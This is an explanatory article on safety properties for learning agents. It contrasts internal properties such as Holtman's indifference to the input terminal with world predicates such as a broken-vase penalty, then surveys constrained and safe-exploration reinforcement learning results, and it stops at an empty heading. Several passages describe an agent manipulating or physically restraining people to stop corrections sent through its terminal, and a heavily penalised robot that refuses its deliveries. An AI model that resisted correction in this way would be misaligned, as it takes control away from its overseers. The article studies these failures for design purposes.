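# Safety Properties Defined on an Agent's Internals and on Measurable States of the World

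## Two kinds of safety property

A safety property of an artificial agent is a statement about the agent, true or false, that its designers want to be true. "This robot never breaks a vase" is a safety property. So is "this robot's choices do not depend on who controls its instructions". The vase sentence concerns the room in which the robot works, while the sentence about instructions concerns the way the robot arrives at its decisions. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, compared statements of both sorts and pointed out a practical difference. A learning agent can satisfy the sentence about instructions from the first moment it acts, but it will typically need experience before anyone can rely on it to spare the vase. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, the ability to match or exceed people at general problem solving.)

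The comparison uses a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

### Agents, worlds and rewards

An agent repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them. For example, a household robot might carry boxes from the hall to the store room. The world state at each time step is everything about the robot's surroundings, including where the boxes are, whether the vase on the side table is whole, who is at home and what they are thinking. It also includes the robot's own cameras and wheels. The robot takes an action, such as rolling forward half a metre, and the house moves to a new world state that depends partly on chance.

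Engineers often use a narrower definition of state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it as a minimal set of variables that, together with later control inputs, determines the system's future behavior. They add that a designer can often leave out variables the task does not need, so position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city traffic. This works for getting boxes to the store room, but it is a little risky for safety, because the task does not need the state to include a vase that the robot might break.

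The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it has sensed and stored into its next action. A reward function scores each step, and the robot tries to maximise the expected sum of those scores. Later rewards usually count for less, because the reward at step *t* is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering a box, γ is 0.9, the straight route past the side table takes 4 steps and the detour takes 6. The straight route is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.6 points, and the detour 10 × 0.9⁶, about 5.3. If the robot knocks the vase off the table on the straight route, neither total changes, because this reward function doesn't include the vase.

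The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the environment's state from the agent's internal state, which the agent updates with each new observation and its policy uses to compute the next action. Safety properties can be defined on either state.

If the robot had the true rule by which the house responds to its actions, it could in principle compute its best policy before acting. Gammelli and colleagues note that the classical algorithms for doing this require a complete model of the environment. Nobody has one for a house, so a learner works from an estimate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes such a learner in very general terms. At every step, the agent adds to its record of observations the state it was in, the action it took and the state that followed. A learning algorithm turns this record into a prediction function, the learned model,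 which estimates how the world responds to actions. The agent then plans inside the learned model and carries out the planned action in the real house.

The record may begin empty or with observations from earlier training in the same environment or in a simulator. Holtman calls a learner perfect if its model eventually equals the true rule. Perfect learning is easy to arrange in some toy worlds but generally impossible in complex real ones, so he requires only that a reasonable learner's model become a good enough approximation after some time.

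The problem is the phrase "after some time". At switch-on, the first step at which a learning agent acts in its real environment, its learned model can be badly wrong. Suppose the robot has never handled ceramics, and its model puts the chance that a nudged vase will topple at 1 per cent when the true figure is 60 per cent. The robot can plan perfectly with this estimate and still break the vase on its first trip. Many learning agents also take some actions at random so that their data eventually cover more of what can happen in the environment, and a random shove can break the vase too.

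### Two sentences about one robot

The house also has an input terminal, such as a panel on the kitchen wall, through which people can send the robot a new reward function or an order to stop. They will probably get the robot's goals slightly wrong at first, and the terminal lets them correct the mistake when they notice it.

An engineer can use the safety property "the robot never breaks a vase" once there is a sensor that checks for broken vases. The sensor evaluates a world predicate, a yes-or-no statement about the world state, in this case `vase_is_broken`. The property requires the predicate to stay false in every world state that the robot's actions lead to. A designer can also add the predicate to the reward function as a penalty term, which reduces the reward whenever the predicate is true.

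This translation leaves out what the robot does. The predicate describes only the condition of the vase, so `vase_is_broken` is also true if the cat knocks the vase over and breaks it. A more elaborate predicate could try to record who was responsible, but determining that from sensor data is much harder than detecting a broken vase.

No such sensor can measure whether a robot's choices depend on who controls its instructions. They don't if the robot does the same thing now whether the next message at its input terminal will come from the owner, a guest or a roll of dice. This property is called indifference. An agent is indifferent to what controls the future value of a variable, in this case the terminal's signal, if its choices stay the same whatever controls that value. Indifference of this sort is an internal property because it is defined only by how the agent computes its decisions,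 without reference to any specific bad event in the world.

Although owners, guests and panels are all parts of the world, the sentence does not single out anything that must not happen to them. "Who controls" covers every possible controller, and the sentence constrains only the step from the robot's inputs to its action. Holtman uses "the signal" to mean the digital copy that the agent's compute core (the hardware and software that calculate its actions) receives and processes. The physical panel belongs to the rest of the world state, so indifference about the signal does not make the agent indifferent about the panel.

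### Holtman's comparison

Holtman makes the comparison while defending a particular design. The agent in the paper has an input terminal, which raises the worry that it would have an incentive to manipulate the people who use the terminal, for instance by delaying an update that would lower its expected reward. Under a property labelled S2, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Holtman concedes that S2 does not remove every incentive to manipulate people. He settles for it because he sees no tractable way to define a direct measure of unwanted manipulation without loopholes, and so no way to build a sensor for it.

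Holtman then compares S2 with what he regards as the more typical kind of safety property, the absence of a negative side effect. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), whose example is a robot that knocks over a vase of water in its path while moving a box across a room. Holtman's version is a mobile robot that never breaks a vase while driving around, with a penalty term triggered by `vase_is_broken`. He cites a simulation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) as an example of this design, which slightly overstates the match. That paper mentions the vase as motivation, but its side-effects test uses a box that the agent should not push into a corner.

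A video system could also evaluate a second predicate, `human_is_restrained`, which is true when the agent uses one of its mobile robots to hold back a person walking towards the input terminal. Restraining that person is one form of the manipulation that S2 is supposed to discourage. Holtman allows that a penalty on this predicate may sometimes add a useful extra layer of protection, though it has its own limitations.

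By contrast, he writes, S2 can "refer to the agent internals only", and neither S2 nor the reward design behind it contains a predicate for any specific unwanted side effect. He concludes from this that a learning agent can be designed to satisfy S2 from its first step. If a property refers to a side effect in the environment, a newly switched-on learner will typically fail to satisfy it with perfect reliability, because "by definition it will have imperfect knowledge about the effects of its actions".

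The words "typically" and "perfect reliability" limit the claim. A robot could keep the vase whole on its first day if it arrived with a trustworthy account of which movements are safe, but that knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than its own experience in the house. A robot that stands still will probably keep the vase whole too.

Holtman's claim that a learner *can* satisfy S2 from the start applies to his design and others built like it. He doubts that a typical Q-learning agent, which refines a table of action values by trial and error, would satisfy S2 exactly if the table began with random numbers. His own learner has a separate model of the world and a planner that uses it, and it satisfies S2 because of how the two fit together. Not every modern robot has these parts. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards end-to-end systems, some of which learn a direct mapping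 from sensor input to action. It is much less obvious where a designer would put an internal property in such a system, or how anyone would confirm that it was there.

Satisfying S2 at switch-on also does not make the robot competent. If its learned model is poor, the robot could be perfectly indifferent to the next signal from the panel and still run into a person who is on the way to the panel to send it.

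### What one run can show

The two sentences also differ in the evidence needed to detect a violation. If a camera records the house for a day and the robot breaks the vase, the recording shows it and refutes the claim that the robot never breaks vases. A day without breakages does not prove the claim.

Computer scientists have a precise account of statements like this. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent a run of a system as a trace, which is a sequence of states. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every run is in the set. One of their examples is the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. They use "safety property" in a stricter sense than Holtman does, requiring every violation to contain a bad thing that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can remedy. The rule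 that the vase never breaks is a safety property in this sense, because repairing the vase would not undo the violation.

Indifference is a different matter. Suppose the recording shows the robot rolling past the panel at eleven o'clock on its way to the hall. Nothing in the footage settles whether it would have done the same if someone else had been about to use the panel. Holtman's mathematical version of S2 has this comparison built in. Take two worlds that have the same possible states and respond to actions in the same way, except for the process that produces the next signal from the terminal. Let π₁ be the agent's policy in one world and π₂ its policy in the other. S2 requires that

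π₁(*s*) = π₂(*s*) for every world state *s*.

Holtman proves this for his design, given certain conditions on how the terminal connects to the rest of the world.

The formula compares actions only in the same world state, so the robot can still obey instructions. Suppose that at noon the owner would send the boxes to the attic, while a guest would send them to the garden. After noon the robot can head for different places in the two worlds because it has received different signals, which make the world states different. Before noon, if its instructions and everything else in the house are the same, it must act identically in both. Requiring identical actions for the whole day would prevent the robot from following the different instructions.

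Computer security has dealt with requirements of this kind for decades. Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer formulated in 1982, requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Clarkson and Schneider explain that examining a single run cannot show whether a system meets this requirement, because whether a run is acceptable depends on whether the same run without the high-clearance commands is also possible. They introduced the word hyperproperty for a requirement on a system's whole set of runs. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) counts requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness as hyperproperties.

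An example from Clarkson and Schneider shows that some rules can't be checked one run at a time. A program holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1, or the secret bit, with nothing determining which of the three it picks. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second program always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the rule. But every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so a check that looks at runs individually can't reject the second without also rejecting the first. A robot that lingers near the kitchen panel raises the same difficulty. It may be there to influence what comes through the panel, or because someone left a box by the fridge.

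For some requirements, a counterexample needs only two finite runs. Observational determinism, a relative of noninterference, is an example. As Finkbeiner writes it, any two runs with the same public inputs must show an observer the same outputs at every step. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements 2-safety and prove that checking one on a system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property on two copies of the system running side by side.

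Their paper is not about robots, but the same approach seems applicable to S2. An engineer could start two copies of the agent in identical world states, put a different process behind each terminal, and check whether the copies choose different actions. This is possible in a simulator but not in a real house, where nobody can repeat the same morning with a different person at the panel. If the robot picks some actions at random, the two copies may also act differently without violating indifference. When Holtman adds random exploration to his agent, he has to assume that both copies draw the same pseudo-random numbers. Even if the copies matched in many trials, other world states would remain untested, so an assurance about all of them has to come from a proof about the design.

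Whether a safety property concerns the world or the agent's internals does not determine whether a violation can be shown with a single run or only with a pair. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, most approaches to side effects measure them against a baseline in which the agent does nothing. "The house ends up no worse than if the robot had stood still" is therefore a statement about the world that takes two courses of events to evaluate. "The planner never looks more than ten steps ahead" is an internal property, yet a violation could show up in a single log of the robot's computations.

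### Three questions for any safety property

Three questions are useful to ask about any proposed safety property. The first is whether it is defined in terms of an event that a sensor can detect, the agent's own computation, or both. The second is whether a learner can satisfy it at its first step and, if so, what knowledge or construction makes that possible. The third is what harm can still happen while the property holds.

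A robot can satisfy the vase sentence perfectly and still cause other damage. Amodei and colleagues observe that the same robot might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that designers may not be able to identify and penalise every possible disruption. Indifference to the terminal's signal does not protect the sockets, the walls or the vase. It does not even fully protect the person walking to the panel, because an indifferent robot could still obstruct them for reasons unrelated to the next signal.

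## A penalty for breaking a vase

A penalty for breaking a vase is one of the simplest ways to build a world predicate into a robot's goals. A camera checks the vase on the side table, and the robot loses *c* points when `vase_is_broken` becomes true. Even if the camera never makes a mistake and the robot never interferes with it (a separate problem), the robot still has to predict, before it moves, whether the camera will detect a broken vase.

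Some designs subtract points at every step for as long as the vase stays broken. In that case, *c* is the discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.9, an indefinite loss of 5 points per step adds up to 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 points.

### The decision rule

Let *g* be the extra reward that the robot gets by taking the shortcut past the side table instead of the detour. With the routes described earlier, *g* was about 1.2 points, and 1 is close enough here. Let *p̂* be the robot's estimate of the chance that the shortcut breaks the vase, and assume that the detour never does. The robot takes the shortcut when

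*g* > *p̂* × *c*.

With *g* = 1 and *c* = 50, it takes the shortcut whenever its estimate is below 1/50, or 0.02.

Now suppose the shortcut breaks the vase 30 per cent of the time, but the robot's learned model, which is otherwise correct, starts with an estimate of 0.01. The robot therefore calculates an expected penalty of 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 points. This is less than the 1 point it gains from the shortcut, so it takes the shortcut. The true expected penalty is 0.3 × 50, or 15 points, so each trip leaves the robot 14 points worse off on average than the detour would.

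The robot corrects that number by breaking vases, and how many it breaks depends on how much weight the starting estimate carries. Suppose the robot treats 0.01 as if it came from 100 earlier trips with one breakage, and the household replaces the vase each time. If the robot breaks the vase on its first trip, the estimate rises to 2/101, just under 0.02, so it takes the shortcut again. It switches to the detour after breaking a second vase, and breaking two takes about seven trips on average. If the same estimate carried the weight of 1,000 earlier trips, the robot would usually break eleven vases before switching.

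Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but the error can last longer. A robot that starts with an estimate of 0.05 takes the detour every time, so it collects no data about the shortcut. If the true chance is 0.001, the robot never corrects its estimate unless it sometimes explores at random.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* shows that this kind of learning can take many mistakes even in a tiny world. In one experiment, a robot has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, which would break it and end the episode. The designers supplied the distance to the nearest water at every step, but neither of the two learning algorithms they tested had a way to use it as a constraint. Both algorithms eventually solved the task, after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

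### Raising the price

Increasing the penalty *c* makes the robot respond more strongly to the risks already in its model, but it adds no information about which movements break vases. In the example, where the robot's estimate is 0.01, any penalty above 100 sends it round the long way. But the designer chose 100 knowing that estimate. If the estimate were 0.0001, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000. If the robot's model contained no record of a breakage and put the chance at zero, no penalty would be high enough, because the rule multiplies the penalty by the estimate.

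A very large *c* also interferes with useful work. Delivering a box by the detour is worth about 5.3 points, so with *c* = 10,000 the robot will refuse the delivery if it estimates the chance of breaking the vase at more than roughly 1 in 1,900. If its model puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 for every trip through the hall, perhaps only because it has little data, the robot will stay parked by the front door. This keeps the vase safe, but the boxes stay in the hall and the robot makes no trips that could correct its estimate.

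*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes how both problems arise in practice with methods that set a penalty multiplier on unsafe events. Small multipliers often lead to unsafe policies and large ones to overcautious policies that rarely finish the task, and the results depend heavily on how the designer tunes the method.

### A limit instead of a price

Most research on safe reinforcement learning replaces the price with a limit. Let *b*ₜ be 1 if a vase breaks at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and let *r*ₜ be the ordinary reward for the task. The designer chooses a limit *d* and asks for the policy that

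maximises E[Σ γ^*t* *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γ^*t* *b*ₜ] ≤ *d*,

where E is the expected value over everything that might happen. The technical name for a problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process. The designer no longer has to decide how many points a vase is worth, only how many breakages to tolerate.

Ignoring the discount, suppose the household tolerates an average of 0.05 breakages per trip. Taking the shortcut causes 0.3 breakages on average, so the best permitted policy takes it on one trip in six, since 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05. A limit on an expected value therefore permits some broken vases, and a policy that maximises reward will tend to use up the allowance. The limit also does not correct a wrong model. With its estimate of 0.01, the robot calculates that it can take the shortcut on every trip and stay well within the limit, but the true breakage rate would then be six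 times the limit.

Primal–dual methods, a common family of algorithms for constrained problems, enforce a limit by adjusting a penalty λ. They run the current policy, measure the quantity being limited, and raise λ if it is above the limit or lower λ if it is below. In the vase example, that quantity is how often vases break, and λ should settle near 3.3, where 0.3 × λ equals the 1 point gained from the shortcut and the robot has no reason to prefer either route.

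Setting *d* to zero gives a hard constraint. Since *b*ₜ is never negative, its expected total can be zero only if the probability of ever breaking a vase is zero. Wagner and colleagues argue that this is the right formulation when a violation means a catastrophe, such as a collision between a robot and a person, and that a positive limit suits quantities like battery use. They also point out that, in methods that adjust a penalty, the penalty can never decrease when the limit is zero, because the measured total can't fall below the limit. If the penalty starts too low, the policy may be unsafe, and if it starts too high, it stays too high.

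### Violations during training

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often learners exceed a limit during training. Their simulated robots had to reach a target in a square area containing five obstacles. One robot was a point that could move in any direction, and the other had to steer like a wheeled vehicle. The cost rose as a robot came closer to an obstacle and jumped if it hit one.

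Their method, RL-SGF, adjusts the policy repeatedly. Before each adjustment, it runs the current policy for 100 episodes (200 for the wheeled robot) and uses the results to estimate the expected reward, the expected cost, and how a small change to the policy would affect each. It then chooses an adjustment that improves the reward while keeping a cautious forecast of the new cost within the limit. The adjustment can be larger if the current policy is well within the limit.

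They compared RL-SGF with a primal–dual method, run from two different initial penalty weights, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 method also designed to keep the policy within the limit after each update. The table gives the percentage of policies produced during training whose estimated expected cost was within the limit, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Point robot | Wheeled robot |
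|---|---|---|
| Primal–dual, starting price 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |
| Primal–dual, starting price 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |

Training the point robot took 1,500 updates, so on average RL-SGF produced less than one policy over the limit per run, CPO about two, and the primal–dual method with a starting penalty of zero about 1,100. For the wheeled robot, over 4,000 updates, the numbers were about 7, 11 and 3,900. The poor result for a starting penalty of zero is expected from the decision rule, because a learner that isn't penalized for collisions has no reason to avoid them until the penalty has risen. Mestres and colleagues note that a primal–dual method will inevitably violate the constraint during training if its penalty starts below the right value.

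The high percentages for RL-SGF and CPO don't measure collisions. A policy within the limit has an acceptable *expected* cost, but it can still hit things. According to Mestres and colleagues, if later steps count as much as earlier ones, such a policy completes a run without a collision with probability greater than 1 − β*T*, where β is a setting of the cost function and *T* is the number of steps. For the point robot, β was 0.01 and *T* was 50, so the formula guarantees only that more than half the runs are free of collisions. For the wheeled robot, β was 0.05, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. The actual collision rates may have been much lower than these bounds allow.

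The point robot also had a lot of help at the start. The researchers used the positions of the obstacles to build a starting policy that pushed the robot away from them. RL-SGF's guarantee throughout training depends on a safe start like this, and methods designed to avoid violations from the first episode need one too. The wheeled robot started with random settings that usually exceeded the limit, so that experiment tested how quickly each method could recover. RL-SGF and CPO both recovered much faster than the primal–dual method.

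### Violations by finished policies

Wagner and colleagues instead wanted a policy that is safe after training, and assumed that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm. At each update, their method, SB-TRPO, calculates how much a small change to the policy could reduce the cost. The update must achieve a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75 per cent in the main experiments, and the method uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward.

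They tested it on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of zero for the rival methods. In the Goal task, a robot has to reach a target while avoiding hazards and objects such as vases. Each method had five training runs of 20 million steps. The table shows the results at the end of training for a simple two-dimensional robot on the hardest level of this task.

| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average cost per episode | Average reward |
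|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 110 | 7.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 17 | 0.11 |
| CPO | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | 8.7 | −2.5 |

The two Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty on violations, and C-TRPO is a relative of CPO. The safer methods in this table earn less reward, and a negative reward means the robot tended to end up further from its target. In videos of the same task with a car-like robot, CPO and C-TRPO often kept away from the part of the area with the hazards. Of the methods that get useful work done, SB-TRPO has the fewest violations, but almost a third of its episodes still contain at least one. Its average cost is 18 and episodes without violations add nothing to it, so the episodes with violations must average more than 50, which means some involve more than a single slight touch.

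Results were much better on easier tasks. SB-TRPO completed 99 per cent of episodes without a violation when a car had to circle inside a boundary, and every episode when a hopping robot had to stay below a speed limit. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

Wagner and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining gap comes from the cost signal. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it learns very little from a near miss. `vase_is_broken` has the same weakness, because it is false for a vase that rocks on its base and settles again. In the experiment by Mestres and colleagues, the cost rises with proximity, which gives a warning before a collision. This requires a sensor that can measure the distance to everything the robot should avoid.

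They also gave some of the rival methods a cost limit of 15 instead of zero. In a task where a swimming robot had to obey a speed limit, the share of episodes in which CPO committed no violations fell from 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In the circling task it fell from 99 to 54 per cent, though there the robot did earn considerably more reward. The learners used the violations that the looser cost limit permitted, much like the robot that takes the shortcut on one trip in six.

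### Where the vase came from

The vase began as an illustration in a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example throughout. One of the robot's failures was to knock over a vase because it could clean faster that way. They mentioned a negative reward for this as the obvious remedy if the designer had thought of the vase in advance, but they did not test it.

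In the box test that Holtman cited as a simulation of this remedy, the agent's reward does not include the penalty. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also subtracts 10 points for pushing the box into a corner and 5 for leaving it against a wall, but only from a separate performance score that the agent never sees. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, reports that the direct route gets a reward of 45 and a performance score of 35, while the careful route gets 43 on both.

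The shortcut therefore earns the agent 2 points and carries no penalty. Both algorithms in the original experiment learned to collect the high visible reward regardless of where the box ended up. The simulation shows what happens when the reward function lacks a penalty, but Holtman cited it for nearly the opposite point. If the designers had included the 10-point penalty in the visible reward, the decision rule would have favoured the careful route as soon as the agent had learned what a push does.

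*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) includes a gridworld in which a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and an agent with no penalty did almost perfectly. The experiment tested general penalties for changing the environment, with no term for a broken vase, and some of them led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) also includes a vase world among its tests, again for a penalty that needs no list of harms. Of all these experiments, the Goal task in Safety Gymnasium is closest to Holtman's example, because the learner receives a cost for specified kinds of damage.

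### Harms nobody listed

Suppose the robot eventually learns every probability in the house exactly. The penalty for breaking the vase makes it take the detour, which keeps the vase whole but crosses a rug. Pushing a box over the rug may dirty it, an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020). Going round the rug would take one more step and reduce the value of the delivery from about 5.3 points to 4.8. There is no penalty for dirtying the rug, so *c* is zero for the rug and the decision rule becomes *g* > 0. The robot therefore crosses the rug on every trip, even if it is certain that it will leave a stain.

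More training will not solve this problem. Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects, which would remain even with unlimited data, from unsafe exploration, where the objective is right but the learner has too little data. They warn that an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage if its objective leaves out the thing it disrupts. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provides some evidence from a simulated environment built to measure side effects, where trained agents performed well at their tasks but tended to cause large side effects.

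The owner can add `rug_is_dirty`. Krakovna and colleagues describe this as the usual approach, in which designers adjust the reward function by hand, one unwanted behaviour at a time. They call it tedious and point out that it misses any side effect the designer neither foresaw nor observed. They relate this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged.

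Lists of explicit penalties can still be useful. Amodei and colleagues observe that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so much of what a designer learns on one task could carry over to another. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) accept that explicit penalties can be sufficient for agents that work in a narrow set of environments. A robot in a warehouse with bare floors and identical shelves might need only a short list.

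A home needs a longer list, and each entry raises the same problems. For dirt, someone has to build a sensor, set a penalty or a limit, and wait while the robot learns which movements leave stains, probably by making some. The owner is also likely to learn what the list is missing by finding damage. If the boxes loosen a pipe slightly on each trip, the owner will not add the pipe to the list until it has leaked and wet the wall.

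## Learners that respect a limit from their first episode

Suppose the loosened pipe starts to leak while the owner is out, and the robot finds two identical valves under the sink. One shuts off the water, and the other sends full pressure into the damaged joint, which would burst and flood the house. The owner has listed `house_is_flooded` as a forbidden event, but the robot has never handled a valve, and it has to turn one now.

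Let *q* be the probability that the robot's rule picks the left valve. If the left valve is the bad one, the house floods with probability *q*. In a mirror-image house, where the right valve is the bad one, it floods with probability 1 − *q*. The robot's sensors and memory contain the same information in both houses, so *q* is the same in both. The two probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the houses the chance of a flood is at least 50 per cent. No rule can guarantee better odds than a coin toss. Extra computing power would not help, because the robot can learn which valve is bad only by turning one.

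*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In the paper's version, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so no learner can guarantee a high reward without further assumptions. Indifference to the input terminal's signals avoids this problem because it does not depend on which valve is which.

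The robot could also leave both valves alone. An engineer can build in the assumption that standing still is harmless. This assumption about the world is true in most homes most of the time, but it fails when a pipe is leaking.

### Exploring until something breaks

A robot that survives its first choice must still decide how much to explore. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under an assumption about the environment, an agent that explores enough to guarantee near-optimal behavior in the long run, whatever computable environment it is in, will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

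Their result concerns asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This requirement is weak because it considers only what the agent can still achieve, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do from inside the trap would be better.

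The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, which rules out near-maximal reward forever in the true environment. It then says that for any event *E*, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause or witness *E*, or reach a point after which *E* is inaccessible. *E* is accessible as long as some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action would have at least a fixed chance ε of bringing *E* about. If *E* is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or what the paper calls incapacitated. A weaker form of optimality, which only requires the average gap to shrink to zero, gives the slightly weaker conclusion that *E* happens or stops being *regularly* accessible.

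The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pushed the vase ten times and never does so again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh push. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be optimal in every environment. It must therefore keep pushing whenever it can. If each push breaks the vase with probability at least ε, the chance that the vase survives *n* pushes is at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which goes to zero as *n* grows. If ε is 1 per cent, that chance is below 1 per cent after 500 pushes.

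The theorem applies to a broken vase as much as to a destroyed robot, provided the event shows up in the agent's observations. Losing access to the event can be harmless, for instance if the owner gives the vase away. The theorem gives no time for the breakage, and it applies only to agents that initially treat every computable environment as possible.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and so gave up asymptotic optimality. An agent can make the same choice. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of ½ at every step, while a second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 after that, if that step ever comes. A Bayesian agent with a particular set of starting beliefs should try the second action at the beginning. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, a further attempt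 is worth at most about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so it stops exploring. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent will miss the higher reward.

### A known safe policy

The most direct way to protect the vase from the first trip onward is to give the robot a policy already known to be safe. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents a learner that falls back on such a policy whenever it has too little data to rely on any other.

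In the vase example, the safe policy is the detour. It breaks nothing, so it stays below the household's limit of 0.05 breakages per trip by a margin ξ of 0.05. Before each trip, the learner estimates the reward of other policies optimistically and their safety pessimistically. It looks for a policy with a high reward estimate whose safety estimate still meets the limit. If even its most cautious candidate fails this test, it runs the safe policy for that trip and adds the results to its data.

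The margin allows exploration. Even if the robot assumes that the shortcut always breaks the vase, it can take the shortcut at random on one trip in twenty and stay within the limit, because the assumed chance of breaking the vase on any trip is then 1/20 × 1 = 0.05. The proof relies on such mixtures of the safe policy and the best one. As data accumulate, the pessimistic estimates improve, and more policies fall within the limit according to those estimates.

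Kitamura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs satisfies the limit, where the designer chooses δ. The number of episodes in which it falls back on the safe policy is at most a constant times

*m*³ *H*⁴ ln(*KH*/δ) / ξ²,

where *m* is the number of features that describe the world, *H* the number of steps in an episode and *K* the number of episodes. Doubling the number of episodes therefore adds only a fixed amount to the bound. Halving the margin quadruples it, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by roughly 16.

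The guarantee also requires the world's response to actions to be a linear function of features that the designer knows. The designer must know the reward and safety scores too, every episode must start from the same state, and there can be only one constraint. A robot with separate limits for the vase, the rug and the pipe would need an extension that the paper does not work out.

"Zero violation" means that the *expected* number of breakages on each trip stays within the limit, so some vases can still break. The designer can't rule this out by setting the limit to zero, because a safe policy has to stay below the limit by a positive margin and no policy can break fewer than zero vases. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot never breaks a vase.

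### A trusted set of models

Sometimes nobody can name a safe policy, but an engineer knows roughly how the robot and the house behave. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this kind of knowledge in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They call safety during exploration "ill-posed" without prior knowledge, because nobody could certify any policy as safe.

The learner starts with a rough model and a known bound on how wrong it can be. Together these define a set of possible models, which must include the true one. There must also be at least one policy that keeps the expected cost below the limit, with some margin, under *every* model in the starting set. The learner can find such a policy without knowing the true model by checking policies against the set.

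Suppose the set contains three models of the shortcut, with breakage probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, and the limit is again 0.05 per trip. Taking the shortcut every time would satisfy the limit in the first model but exceed it in the other two, so the robot may not take it every time. Driving past the table slowly and at a greater distance might satisfy the limit in all three. Data from those trips could eventually rule out the 0.1 and 0.3 models, if they are wrong, and let the robot take the shortcut.

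Real robots have infinitely many possible models, so the method draws a finite number at random. With enough draws, at least one will probably be very close to the true model. To allow for the remaining difference, the learner requires its policy to satisfy a slightly stricter limit in all the sampled models. As data come in, it clips the samples to fit what it has observed. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the limit. The proof can require many samples, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice.

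The learner must also collect a minimum amount of new information in each episode, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can provide that much. Its final policy is close to the best one it can reach through a continuous series of safe changes from its starting policies. It will not find any better safe policy that it could reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

In simulated pendulum swing-up tasks, the method stayed within the limit throughout training, but a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. The researchers then tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past a tyre, with a cost for energy lost in collisions. They first trained it on recordings of real driving because, by their own argument, the task would otherwise have been ill-posed. Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit, while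 a version using only an average cost estimate had higher costs during training. The theorem assumes a different kind of model from the ensemble of neural networks used for the car, so this result is evidence that the approach can work outside the theorem's conditions.

The safety guarantee depends on the true model being in the set. If the engineer's set for the shortcut contained only probabilities between 0.01 and 0.03 and the true probability were 0.3, every check would pass and the robot would take the shortcut on its first trip, just as it would with a single wrong estimate.

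### Blocking unsafe actions

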